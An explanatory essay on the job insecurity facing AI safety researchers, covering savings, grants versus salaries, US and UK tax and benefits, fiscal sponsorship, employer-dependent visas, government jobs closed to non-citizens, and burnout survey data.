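A PhD offers years of funding, and MATS found that its extension fellows had more success entering academia than joining the labs. But a PhD is slow to arrange, since most programmes admit students once a year, and some of the fellows hesitated to commit to three or four years in a field that changes so fast.

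Savings are especially important to independent researchers, who usually lack unemployment insurance. A fellow who saved a quarter of MATS's $7,680 monthly stipend for a year would have about $23,000. That would cover four months at the same level of spending, not counting tax or the cost of replacing the housing MATS had provided. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many had other means of support.

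Working on grants can also weaken a worker's fallback options. The researcher who doubted that beginners should work alone also thought that a couple of years of failed independent research would look bad on a CV, while someone with a mediocre PhD at least has the title. This is probably how employers read CVs, but the comparison is a little unfair because it sets a failure against a modest success, and a PhD usually takes longer than two years. A student who quits after two years has no title either, though they may have a supervisor willing to recommend them.

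One reply is that security comes from marketable skills, whatever the CV looks like. A commenter advising newcomers recommended working for some time as a software or machine-learning engineer before moving into safety, saying this would improve their chance of getting a safety job and provide "a very solid plan B". How much security such skills provide depends on the profession.

Going back to ordinary software or machine learning work is a fallback that works best for experienced engineers. One independent researcher wrote that they had given up both income and career prospects for AI safety, but could have returned to ordinary machine learning if not for a feeling of duty. A graduate who went straight from university into fellowships may not have that option. Most of the extension fellows surveyed by MATS worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering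 experience that top labs ask for. AI may also make this fallback less reliable. The organizations that Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and ordinary software companies could easily come to the same view.

Theorists have fewer potential employers. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions. Abram Demski, a member of the team, studies the conditions under which an AI system that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. MIRI (2024) wrote in its June newsletter that parting ways made the most sense, and a reader asked how Demski and his colleagues would support themselves.

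In August, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. The discussions that led to the closure had already taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he then had to apply for grants and look for work. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, which they thought most valuable, but no employer was then paying him to do it. He had also done some of that research in secret, which presumably left other employers and funders with less to judge him by.

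Demski set up a page where readers could pay him monthly, though he did not expect it to become his main income. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary. Others urged him to add higher tiers, and someone soon signed up for $500. Few theorists have readers who would do this, and the payments only supplemented Demski's income.

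Policy specialists fall somewhere in between. They can write for officials, build relationships and steer a proposal through an institution, which are useful skills well beyond AI. But much of their knowledge is about one country's government. Zurek notes that the jobs are often in a particular city, such as Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. A former official can usually look for similar work on another subject. Someone who has only held AI policy fellowships has no engineering career to return to and lacks direct experience of government, which Teichman found to be the main gap among governance candidates. This comparison is mostly inference, because Zurek found almost no recent public information about what governance organizations want.

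### Professionals who leave stable jobs

Mid-career workers should have the strongest fallbacks, since they have a profession and often savings. In 2026 two interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, along with seven organization leaders and recruiters. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

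Many of them found the move harder than any earlier change of career. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another found it hard to get in even after offering to volunteer. Three got a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven eventually felt unable to keep investing in the attempt, and five focused on starting something of their own.

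The interviewers found most of these people through responses to an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also did not separate people who had succeeded from those still trying. The interviews are therefore more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

Employers still complain about a shortage of senior people, despite these accounts and the 670 applications that one organization received for a single post. Technical employers mostly mean people who are senior in AI safety research, and 20 years in law or product management does not provide that experience. Outside experience is more useful in senior operations jobs, but Zurek reports that employers struggle to find people who have both the experience and a commitment to the mission. Several hiring managers told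 the interviewers that they judged commitment partly by attendance at the community's events and programmes, which favours people who have already spent time in it.

Much of that time is unpaid. One interviewee worked nights and weekends without pay, building tools for testing AI models. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) mentions rumours of exploitation, and argues that people are easy to exploit when they care about the cause and need unpaid experience to get paid work. The rumours are hearsay, but the incentive is real. Three of the experienced professionals said they could afford the transition themselves but knew others who could not.

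A good profession can also become a weaker fallback while a person is away from it. The interviewers heard that disruption in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had pushed many experienced people to look for mission-driven work. Someone who left one of those employers for AI safety may find that the old job no longer exists and that former colleagues are applying for the same alternatives. Kelly Bene thinks mid-career entrants have less patience and less room in their lives for a series of temporary posts. A mortgage or children can use up savings much faster than a graduate's expenses would, so an engineer with 15 years' experience may have better options than a new graduate but less time to find work.

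## Missing benefits and the real value of a grant

How long savings last for someone with a mortgage or children also depends on what their grant has to pay for. Employers normally pay for several benefits on top of a salary, and a person on an individual grant has to buy these or go without. In the 2022 online discussion of life on grants, one question was whether a $50,000 grant is better or worse than a $50,000 salary. All three people who answered for the United States said the grant was worse.

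A US employer pays half of the payroll tax that funds Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and old-age health schemes. Most employers also pay most of an employee's health insurance premium. Many provide pension contributions, paid sick and parental leave, and disability insurance, which replaces some income after a serious illness or injury. Some contracts promise notice or severance. An employee who loses a job through no fault of their own can usually claim unemployment insurance, which a self-employed person cannot buy.

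### A $100,000 salary against a $100,000 grant

Payroll tax is the easiest difference to calculate. The 2026 rate is 7.65% for employees and 15.3% for the self-employed, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet*. An employee on $100,000 pays $7,650, and the employer pays the same again. The self-employed rate applies to only 92.35% of profit, as Credit Karma's *what is self employment tax* explains. An independent researcher with $100,000 left after expenses pays 15.3% of $92,350, or about $14,130. The researcher can deduct half of that from taxable income, according to the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*. For someone in the 22% tax bracket, the deduction saves about $1,550 in income tax.

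Health insurance makes almost as much difference. Coverage for a single employee costs an average of $9,804 a year, of which the employee pays only $1,672, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* by KFF, a health policy nonprofit. Independent researchers usually buy a plan on the public Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The benchmark plan for a 40-year-old costs an average of $625 a month, or $7,500 a year, according to KFF's *Marketplace Average Monthly Benchmark Premiums*. The average is $570 a month in California and $817 in New York. These plans also tend to cover less. The deductible, which the patient pays before the plan covers most care, is about $5,300 a year on a standard mid-level plan, compared with an average of $1,955 for employees whose plans have one.

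The table adds two assumptions: an employer pension contribution of 4% of salary, and a disability policy costing $1,500.

| Paid by the worker | $100,000 salary | $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $7,650 | $14,130 |
| Health insurance premium | $1,672 | $7,500 |
| Pension contribution to equal the employer's | $0 | $4,000 |
| Disability insurance | $0 | $1,500 |
| Left before income tax | $90,678 | $72,870 |

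The gap is about $17,800 before income tax. It narrows to about $14,100 after income tax because the researcher can deduct the health premium, the pension contribution and half of the payroll tax. Each extra dollar of grant leaves about 65 cents after income and payroll taxes, so a grant of roughly $121,500 would match the salary. Many self-employed people can also deduct up to a fifth of their business income, which would lower the required grant to about $116,000. An independent researcher in the online discussion used that deduction and still found grant income considerably worse.

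These figures leave out state income tax, and they treat the whole grant as pay. A researcher who also needs a desk, a computer or travel money has to add those costs.

Another participant thought a $50,000 salary costs an employer more like $75,000 or $100,000. That seems too high for taxes and benefits alone, which would add about $15,000 on the same assumptions, so the rest would have to be office space, management and other overheads. The participant also pointed out that grantees can skip benefits they don't need. A healthy 40-year-old could choose the cheapest kind of marketplace plan, which averages $456 a month in KFF's *Average Monthly Marketplace Premiums by Metal Tier*, and someone with an employed partner may be able to join the partner's plan.

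### Insurance subsidies and unpredictable income

The federal government subsidizes marketplace health plans through tax credits. From 2021 to 2025, households with incomes above four times the poverty line could also get the credits, but that expansion has expired and they now pay the full premium, as KFF's *Explaining Health Care Reform* (2026) describes. For 2026 the limit is $62,600 for one person and $128,600 for a family of four, according to KFF's *8 Things to Watch for the 2026 ACA Open Enrollment Period*.

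A single 40-year-old with a $100,000 grant has lost little from this change, because the old cap on the benchmark premium, 8.5% of income, would have been higher than the premium itself. Older entrants have lost much more. In most states a 60-year-old pays about twice as much, or roughly $15,000 to $16,000 a year, which the old cap would have limited to about $7,900.

A researcher who supports a partner and two children on the same grant still qualifies for the insurance subsidy. In 2027 the family would pay at most 10.22% of its income for the benchmark plan, or about $9,500. Employees pay an average of $7,471 for family cover, so the difference is fairly small. But if the partner also earned $50,000, the family would be over the income limit and pay the full price.

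The credits work badly for people who don't know whether their grant will be renewed. Suppose a single researcher has funding until June and expects a taxable income of $50,000 in 2027. Marketplace premiums will rise by an average of 13% that year, according to KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment*, which would put the benchmark plan at about $8,475. The researcher could take a credit of about $3,400 in advance, but would have to repay all of it if a renewal lifted the year's income above a limit of roughly $63,800. Before 2026 the government capped repayments for people who stayed below the limit, but it now reclaims all excess credit from them too. Most people on work visas will lose the credits altogether in 2027.

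Lump-sum grants can cause a similar problem. The independent researcher in the online discussion once received 26 months of pay in one calendar year. The researcher wrote that counting it all as that year's income would have been a catastrophe, but accrual accounting let them spread it over the period of the work. Employees rarely have to think about this because their employer pays them monthly and withholds the tax.

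### Illness, children and losing the work

US federal law does not give private-sector employees a general right to paid sick or parental leave, so how much paid leave adds to the value of a job depends on the employer and the state. Twelve weeks of parental leave on full pay would be worth about $23,000 to someone earning $100,000 a year.

If a funder has paid in advance, the money does not stop when a researcher falls ill. But someone who is ill for two months of a six-month grant has at most four months of work to show when applying for the next one. A new parent who takes twelve weeks off uses up nearly half the grant. Unless the funder adds money or accepts less work, the researcher later faces a weaker application or a gap in pay.

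Most US employers can dismiss people without notice, so a researcher with six months of grant money already in the bank may be safer during those months than an employee. The employee has the advantage afterwards, because unemployment benefits start when pay stops, just when a grantee whose renewal has failed would need them most. The government extended these benefits to independent contractors during the pandemic, but only temporarily.

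### When a stipend is not pay for services

The calculation above treats the grant as business income. US law may treat a fellowship stipend differently. The IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* describes a fellowship grant as money that helps an individual to study or do research. Students working towards a degree can exclude from their income what they spend on tuition and required course costs. Indiana University's *Taxation of Scholarships and Fellowships* explains that anyone not studying for a degree must count the whole stipend as income.

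Whether the researcher also owes self-employment tax depends largely on what the funder gets in return. College of Charleston's *2.2.1 Scholarships, Fellowships, Stipends, Prizes, Awards* traces the distinction to the 1969 case *Bingler v. Johnson*, which contrasts "disinterested generosity" with payment the two sides bargained for. A stipend for six months of learning about AI alignment looks like a fellowship, while payment for building a safety test the funder ordered looks like a contractor's fee. Many AI safety grants fall between the two, and calling a programme a fellowship does not determine whether the tax is due.

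On $100,000, the classification could change the tax bill by more than $12,000, after allowing for the lost deduction. But income exempt from the tax does not count towards Social Security. In 2026 a worker earns a quarter of coverage for each $1,890 of covered earnings, up to four a year, and usually needs recent quarters to qualify for disability benefits. Several years on such income could therefore leave a researcher with less disability protection, especially without a private policy.

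### Grants outside the United States

In the UK, the National Health Service covers residents whether or not they have a job. But self-employed people do not get statutory sick pay, the right to 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year, or the pension contributions that employers must make for most staff. A self-employed mother can usually claim Maternity Allowance, but self-employed fathers get no statutory paternity pay.

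Unlike in the US, the tax difference in the UK favours self-employed people. They pay National Insurance, the British payroll tax, at a lower main rate than employees, and nobody pays the employer's share on their income. A researcher would have extra cash to put towards a pension and time off, but only if the funder gave them everything it would have spent on employing them.

Grantees in Brazil and Sweden report that they do not have to pay income tax on research grants. One Long-Term Future Fund grantee in Brazil asked a tax lawyer to read the grant agreement. The lawyer concluded that the grant fitted a Brazilian exemption for research donations that bring the donor no advantage, because the money was for research and did not depend on services to the funder. Another grantee wrote that Sweden has a similar exemption, but only if the grant is paid as a lump sum rather than monthly.

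A tax-free grant is worth much more than a taxable one of the same size. In the United States, a single person with a $100,000 grant would have about $75,000 left after federal taxes, before buying any insurance. The United States exempts part of a student's scholarship but taxes an independent researcher's whole stipend, so the Brazilian grantee's guess that research grants are probably tax-free wherever PhD scholarships are is too broad. A tax exemption can also reduce a grantee's benefits. In Sweden, tax-free stipends generally do not count towards a public pension or the income that determines sickness and parental benefits.

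### Can grantees simply ask for more?

If a grant of $121,500 is worth as much as a salary of $100,000, applicants who want the equivalent of that salary can apply for $121,500. Some funders may be open to this. A British grantee of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community-building and other projects beyond AI safety, found its pay generous and thought this was partly to cover taxes, pensions and insurance. The grantee guessed that the fund's managers would happily add another 10–20% if it made someone more productive or a project more sustainable. This is one satisfied grantee's guess, but the increase is close to the 21.5% needed in the US comparison.

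A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund was often keen to support people for about six months to try alignment research, at about 70% of what they could earn in industry. The discount was meant to deter people who mainly wanted the money. Asked whether the fund would pay the market rate if the first grant went well, the manager replied that it sometimes did, but the norm was still 70%.

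Under that norm, an engineer who could earn $100,000 would get a grant of $70,000, or about 58% of the $121,500 needed to match that salary. Adding 20% for benefits would raise the grant to $84,000, or 69% of the matching amount. The manager did not say whether "industry pay" included benefits. If it did, the grant already covered part of the gap.

The fund also made exceptions, taking account of the quality of the research, local living costs and whether the applicant had a family. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn only $50,000 might get all of it or more. So the discount mattered most to well-paid engineers. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* argued in 2021 that a grant could even be a raise for an adjunct professor.

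A discount deters people with expensive health needs or dependants, whatever their motives, though it may well also deter people who are only after money. Applicants may not dare to ask for an exception, even if the funder would have agreed, because it means disclosing a family or an illness while competing for scarce money. The manager's account shows that grantees of the fund, which has now closed, could not assume money for benefits was available on request, but it does not show what other funders pay.

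### Employment through a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor can solve part of the problem by employing the researcher. The sponsor receives the grant, runs the project as part of its own charity, and pays the employer's half of the payroll tax. The researcher can then join the sponsor's health and pension plans, and usually qualifies for unemployment benefit after working there long enough.

Other sponsors only receive the money, check that its use is charitable and pass it on. The researcher remains self-employed and gains no benefits. A grantee therefore needs to know who the legal employer will be before accepting sponsorship. The independent researcher in the online discussion mentioned "virtual research institutes", which can receive grants on behalf of people without a university post in exchange for a share of the money.

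Sponsors commonly keep between 5% and 15% of a grant. On the earlier assumptions, a $100,000 salary with taxes and benefits costs an employer about $121,300, so with a 10% fee the funder would need to give about $135,000. That is about $13,000 to $19,000 more than an individual grant equivalent to the salary. The extra money also pays for accounting and legal compliance, and it gives the researcher access to unemployment benefit. But the job usually ends when the project's money runs out, because the sponsor has no duty to find the researcher other work.

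A staff job at a very small organization may offer much less. US employers of any size must pay their half of the payroll tax, but federal law requires them to offer health insurance only if they have the equivalent of at least 50 full-time staff. The federal right to unpaid family leave also generally applies only if the employer has 50 or more staff. Kairos, with 12 staff in 2026, was far below both thresholds. Federal law does not require states to provide unemployment insurance for workers at charities with fewer than four employees, though some states do. The first employee of a new AI safety nonprofit could therefore have a permanent contract but no health plan or unemployment benefits.

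Many small employers offer benefits voluntarily. In KFF's survey, 67% of firms with ten or more workers offered health insurance, and small firms were more likely than large ones to pay the whole premium for a single employee. The survey left out firms with fewer than ten workers, and many new nonprofits are that small. Even where an employer has a plan, temporary staff may not qualify, and new staff may have to wait up to 90 days to join, so a three-month contract can end before coverage begins.

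## Visas that depend on an employer

An independent alignment researcher from Canada asked online how to move to the United States or the United Kingdom for several years. The researcher already had funding, but the US visa for Canadians required a job. A British visa would allow two years in London without a job, but after that the researcher would need an employer there too. Someone suggested asking a university, but the researcher doubted that one would support a visa for a person on independent funding. In a similar discussion, a reader listed 11 organizations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, that could probably arrange visas for their employees, though this was little help to someone who wanted to stay independent.

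A grant can pay a foreigner's living expenses in a country, but it usually doesn't give them the right to live there. Most work visas require an employer to sponsor the worker, so a foreigner who loses their job can also lose the right to stay. O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, points out that foreign-born scientists in the US, unlike Americans, need government approval at every step of their careers.

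People can sometimes do a short fellowship without a work visa. In its early years, MATS helped participants enter the US and UK as visitors, and a ten-week programme fits within the 90 days that the US visa waiver allows. An extension of 6–12 months exceeds that limit, and visitors cannot take an ordinary job when the fellowship ends.

| Route | Who applies | If the job or funding ends | Use to an independent researcher |
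|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B (US) | the employer | up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave | only if an organization employs them |
| TN (US, for Canadians and Mexicans) | the worker or employer, with a US job offer | the same 60 days | very little |
| O-1 (US) | an employer or agent | the same 60 days | possible with an outstanding record |
| J-1 (US) | the worker, through an approved host | usually 30 days to leave after the programme | possible if a university hosts them |
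| Self-petitioned green card (US) | the researcher | no effect once granted | good, but it can take years |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | the worker, with a licensed employer | usually 60 days from an official notice | very little |
| Global Talent (UK) | the researcher, usually with an endorsement | no immediate effect | good |

### The H-1B lottery and the employers outside it

The H-1B is the main US visa for graduate-level professional work. An employer petitions for a specific person and job, for up to three years at first and usually up to six in total. The government limits new H-1Bs to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution, as McKenzie (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*. Companies normally register candidates in March for jobs that start in October, and a lottery decides which candidates they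 can petition for.

The H-1B lottery now favours well-paid jobs. A December 2025 rule gives candidates at the highest of four official wage levels four entries and those at the lowest level one, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*. If each entry had an independent 15% chance of selection, a candidate with four entries would have about a 48% chance.

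Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organizations and government research bodies are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can skip the lottery and file at any time of year. A small AI safety nonprofit therefore needs to know whether it counts as a research organization. According to CUPA-HR, an association for university personnel staff, research had to be the nonprofit's main activity until January 2025, but now it only has to be one of its fundamental activities.

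A nonprofit needs more than charitable status to qualify for the research exemption. Under the older test, the agency that decides visa petitions refused the exemption to a humanitarian nonprofit that wanted to hire a lawyer (USCIS, 2020). A group that runs experiments on AI models should have a good case under the new test. A group that mainly lobbies or trains newcomers would find it harder to qualify, even with the same donors. Its staff may still qualify individually if they spend at least half their time on work that supports an exempt institution, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

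An independent researcher cannot file an H-1B petition as an individual, but they could set up an organization to sponsor them. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), the rules now allow this even if the researcher has a controlling interest in the organization, subject to conditions. The organization must have a legal presence in the US and a real job to offer. A fiscal sponsor that legally employs the researcher could also file, but it would avoid the lottery only if it qualified as cap-exempt.

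### Two six-figure fees

On September 19, 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The government later clarified that the fee applied only to workers outside the United States. Cap-exempt employers were not generally exempt from the fee, so a nonprofit hiring from abroad might have had to pay as much as a large technology company. For a nonprofit with five staff, the fee could equal a year's salary for one employee. Stony Brook University's *H-1B $100,000 Fee* required departments to get approval from a dean and a vice president before making a final offer that would trigger the fee, and barred the new employee from paying it.

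Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a judge in a separate case blocked it on September 30. The Department of Homeland Security has suspended collection while the litigation continues, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, updated on November 23.

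DHS proposed a different charge in August. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every petition under the annual cap, including petitions for people already in the country. Universities, nonprofit research organizations and government research bodies would not pay. Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that employers extending the status of someone already counted under the cap would also be exempt. An immigration lawyer whom McKenzie quotes said the proposal contains no refund if a petition fails or the employer withdraws it. DHS took comments until September 24, and the rule was still a proposal in late November.

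Small research nonprofits would do much better under the proposed fee than under the first one. A for-profit safety start-up or a charity whose work does not count as research would do worse. Even uncertain fees may deter employers. Consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier, according to government figures cited by the National Immigration Forum. Yet employers still filed enough petitions to fill the cap for the next fiscal year. The first fee applied only to people abroad, which probably explains much of the difference.

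A third proposal would affect people at the start of their careers. Under the Optional Practical Training scheme, foreign graduates of US universities can usually work for one year after their degree, or three in science and engineering. They can be self-employed in their own field during the first year, so it is one of the few times when a foreigner can live on an individual grant in the US. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge universities $70,000 for the first period and $30,000 for any later one. O'Brien thinks these fees would essentially destroy the scheme. Comments closed on November 9.

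### What happens when the job ends

An H-1B worker who loses a job currently has up to 60 days, or until their authorized stay ends if that is sooner, to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This grace period is available once in each authorized period and does not allow the person to work, as Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The same rule covers O-1 and TN workers. Officials can shorten the period, but the law firm Seyfarth says they have rarely done so.

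Workers can extend their stay by filing the right application within the 60 days. According to BAL's *USCIS lists options for laid-off nonimmigrant workers* (2024), one option is to apply for a different temporary status, such as a spouse's dependant or a visitor. Neither status normally brings an immediate right to work.

On September 11, 2026, DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. It wants to tie a worker's status directly to the job behind it, according to the official abstract on NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). De Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that some workers would become removable as soon as they stopped working for their sponsor. The comment period ended on November 10, and the grace period remains in place for now.

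Workers may also find it harder to extend a visa, even if they keep the same job. Officials normally defer to an earlier approval when the facts have not changed, but Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions* reports that USCIS wants to drop that rule. A foreign researcher whose grant is renewed could then still lose the job because an official judged the same work differently.

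### US routes for people with a strong record

The O-1 visa is for people with extraordinary ability. It has no annual limit or lottery and lasts up to three years at first. Applicants without a major international prize usually have to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as awards, scholarly articles, judging others' work, and high pay. A researcher with well-cited conference papers may have a stronger case than one who publishes mainly on online forums, even if people in AI safety admire the forum posts.

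The researcher still needs someone to file a petition. USCIS instructions allow an agent to file for people who are traditionally self-employed, or who use agents to arrange short jobs with many employers. Researchers on grants fit this description less well than musicians and actors do, because a grant often pays for open-ended study rather than specific services under a contract.

The J-1 exchange-visitor visa comes closest to what the Canadian had in mind. An approved institution, often a university, hosts the scholar, and an outside grant can provide the funding. But if the grant ends and nothing replaces it, the scholar can no longer show enough money to live on, and the host may end the visit. Some J-1 visitors must then spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, unless they obtain a waiver. McKenzie reports that DHS finalized a four-year limit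 on exchange visitors' stays in summer 2026.

A green card gives permanent residence, and researchers can petition for two kinds themselves, without an employer. One is for extraordinary ability and has a standard similar to the O-1's. The other, the National Interest Waiver, is for people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability whose work has substantial merit and national importance. They must also be well placed to carry out that work, which a record of grants could help to show. Green card holders can live on individual grants, join a lab or go without work for a while, so they face almost none of the insecurity that comes from immigration status.

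The US limits how many employment-based and some family-based green cards can go to people from any one country, and applicants born in India or China can wait years or even decades for one. A pending petition does not by itself give anyone the right to live in the US, so most researchers need an employer-based visa for as long as they wait.

### Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas in the UK

The British Skilled Worker visa resembles the H-1B but has no lottery. The employer needs a licence from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, and the job must meet skill and salary requirements. The general salary minimum rose to £41,700 in July 2025, with lower rates for some new entrants and people with PhDs. Small nonprofits can get a licence, but they must pay for it and keep records on the people they sponsor.

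If the job ends, the employer must tell the Home Office, which normally cuts the worker's remaining permission to 60 days. The period runs from the Home Office's decision, whereas in the US it starts when the job ends, so people in the UK often have somewhat longer. Another licensed employer can hire the worker at any time of year, but the worker has to apply for a new visa before starting. An individual grant does not count as a sponsored job.

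The Global Talent visa doesn't depend on an employer. Most applicants first need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or the Royal Academy of Engineering. Some qualify through a university post, an approved fellowship or a research grant held at a recognized institution, and others submit their record for expert review. The visa lasts up to five years at a time, and holders can change jobs or work for themselves without asking the Home Office.

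Losing a grant therefore has no immediate effect on the right to stay. But when holders apply to extend the visa or settle permanently, they have to show that they have earned money in their field, so a long gap in funding could cause trouble. They also cannot claim most state benefits in the meantime.

The Global Talent visa looks like the best option for the Canadian researcher if their work is strong enough for an endorsement. The two-year visa they mentioned could give them time to build a record. Canadians can now extend it by a year, but none of that time counts towards settlement. The researcher was also happy to work remotely from Canada, which requires no visa.

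### How visas affect moves between employers

A researcher who has only worked for cap-exempt employers normally has to enter the lottery to join a company, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. If the proposed fee took effect, the company would also have to pay $103,265. This gives foreign researchers at nonprofits a reason to stay, even if a lab offers better pay and longer contracts.

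Moving from a lab to a nonprofit is easier. A lab employee who has already been through the lottery can join a nonprofit and later return to a company without entering it again, as long as they still have time left on the H-1B. But the visa still gives some employees a reason to stay at the lab. They cannot leave to live on an individual grant, because H-1B holders can work only for employers that have petitioned for them. An employee whose company is sponsoring a green card may also have to repeat much of the process after changing jobs.

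Large labs have several ways around the H-1B lottery. They can pay lawyers to prepare an O-1 petition, and their salaries help meet one of the visa's criteria. They can also hire someone in a foreign office, such as London, and after a year transfer them to the US on an L-1 visa, which has no annual cap. A five-person nonprofit rarely has a foreign office or a lawyer on staff.

A company can also partner with a cap-exempt institution. The law firm Klasko describes arrangements in which the worker's activities directly advance a university's or nonprofit's mission, and says that the worker can hold a job subject to the cap at the same time. So a researcher could keep an exempt post at a nonprofit and take a second job at a lab without going through the lottery. But if the nonprofit closed, the second job would normally become subject to the cap.

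Visa options also depend on nationality. Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions can use TN status, and Australians can use the similar E-3 (both listed in Stony Brook University's *Alternative Immigration Categories for Faculty, Researchers, and Visitors*). Neither involves the H-1B lottery, so a Canadian can leave a nonprofit for a lab much more easily than an Indian colleague in the same job.

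The points above follow from the visa rules. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in AI safety have stayed in a job, or turned one down, because of a visa.

### A five-person nonprofit closes

Suppose a researcher from India works at a cap-exempt nonprofit with five staff. The researcher's H-1B runs until 2029, but they have never been through the lottery. On February 15, 2027, the nonprofit learns that its main funder will not renew its grant, and it closes on March 31.

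Under current rules, the researcher has until May 30 to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. The simplest solution is a job at another cap-exempt nonprofit, which can file a petition immediately. The researcher can usually start work as soon as USCIS receives it. But the new employer has to interview, choose and sponsor the researcher within 60 days of the closure, or about 15 weeks of the bad news, and at least one hiring process in AI safety has taken eight months.

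A lab would have only a few weeks to make an offer and register the researcher for the March lottery. If the researcher were selected, the job could start on October 1, four months after the grace period ended. If the lab missed the deadline, the next lottery would allow a start in October 2028, a year and a half after the nonprofit closed. The lab's best option might be an O-1 visa, if the researcher's record were good enough, or a job in its London office.

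Even if a funder offered the researcher a one-year individual grant on April 1, the grant would not allow them to stay in the US to do the work. They could do it from India, if the funder could get the money there. US law requires an employer that dismisses an H-1B worker early to offer to pay the reasonable cost of the journey home, but the nonprofit may have no money left.

An American colleague who loses the same job can live on savings, take a grant or spend six months looking for the right post. If DHS abolishes the grace period, the Indian researcher will need a new petition on file by March 31, about six weeks after the bad news. Foreign staff at a nonprofit that hides its money troubles until the last day would then have no time to get a new petition filed.

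### Government jobs closed to non-citizens

Policy specialists who are not US citizens also cannot fall back on most jobs in the US federal government. According to USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, an executive order restricts the competitive civil service, which covers many ordinary federal posts, to US citizens and nationals. Agencies can get permission to make exceptions. A separate law bars the government from paying most non-citizens, although the Library of Congress lists exceptions for refugees and for green card holders seeking citizenship. Many national security jobs require a security clearance, which is generally for citizens only, according to Go Government, a careers site.

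Congress is slightly more open. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* notes that some congressional staff jobs are open to green card holders, though these jobs are even harder for them to get. State and local governments generally don't require citizenship, as Harvard Law School tells its foreign students, but applicants still need permission to work. Many think tanks also hire non-citizens. One technology policy fellowship accepted non-citizens only if they could take a placement without visa sponsorship, which excluded many people on temporary visas.

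These limits also make it harder to build a career outside government, because employers look for direct government experience that a foreigner in Washington has trouble getting. The Canadian researcher would find it easier to get that experience in London. Most British civil service posts are open to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, although security vetting can require several years' residence in the UK.

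## Does insecurity drive people out of the field?

A foreign researcher whose visa ends with their job may have to leave AI safety even if they want to stay. The broader claim is that insecurity also drives out people who are free to remain. On this account, uncertain income leads to a funding gap or to strain, such as anxiety and burnout, and the gap or strain then makes them leave.

To show that insecure income causes strain, researchers would have to compare people who do similar work on different terms, or the same people before and after their terms change. A high rate of burnout among grant-funded workers would not be enough, because the work might be just as stressful with a permanent contract. To show that strain or a gap in funding causes people to leave, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare those who experienced either one with similar people who did not.

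The answer also depends on what counts as leaving. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which covers scientists in 38 countries, distinguishes intending to leave from leaving, and leaving an institution from leaving academia. It counts scientists as having left when they stop publishing in academic journals. That test would wrongly count some AI safety researchers as having left, because they can move into policy or publish only on online forums and still be working in the field.

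### Burnout and thoughts of leaving

People in AI safety usually quote figures from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, a website with psychological tests and exercises. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Of the respondents, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of their work. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

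Between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. With samples that small, chance alone could move the 45% figure by about 9 to 13 percentage points in either direction. A bigger problem is that the call for volunteers described a survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems, which would appeal most to people who had struggled with them. Clearer Thinking also invited people who worked on climate change, animal welfare or global health, and people who had already stopped such work. Greenberg gave no separate results for AI safety. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how many of the 45% actually left.

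Greenberg reported no results on job security, contract length or funding. The most common challenge was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%). Guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%) were slightly less common than burnout, while loneliness (32%) and fear of death (22%) were much less common. Insecure work could contribute to several of these challenges, as could other things.

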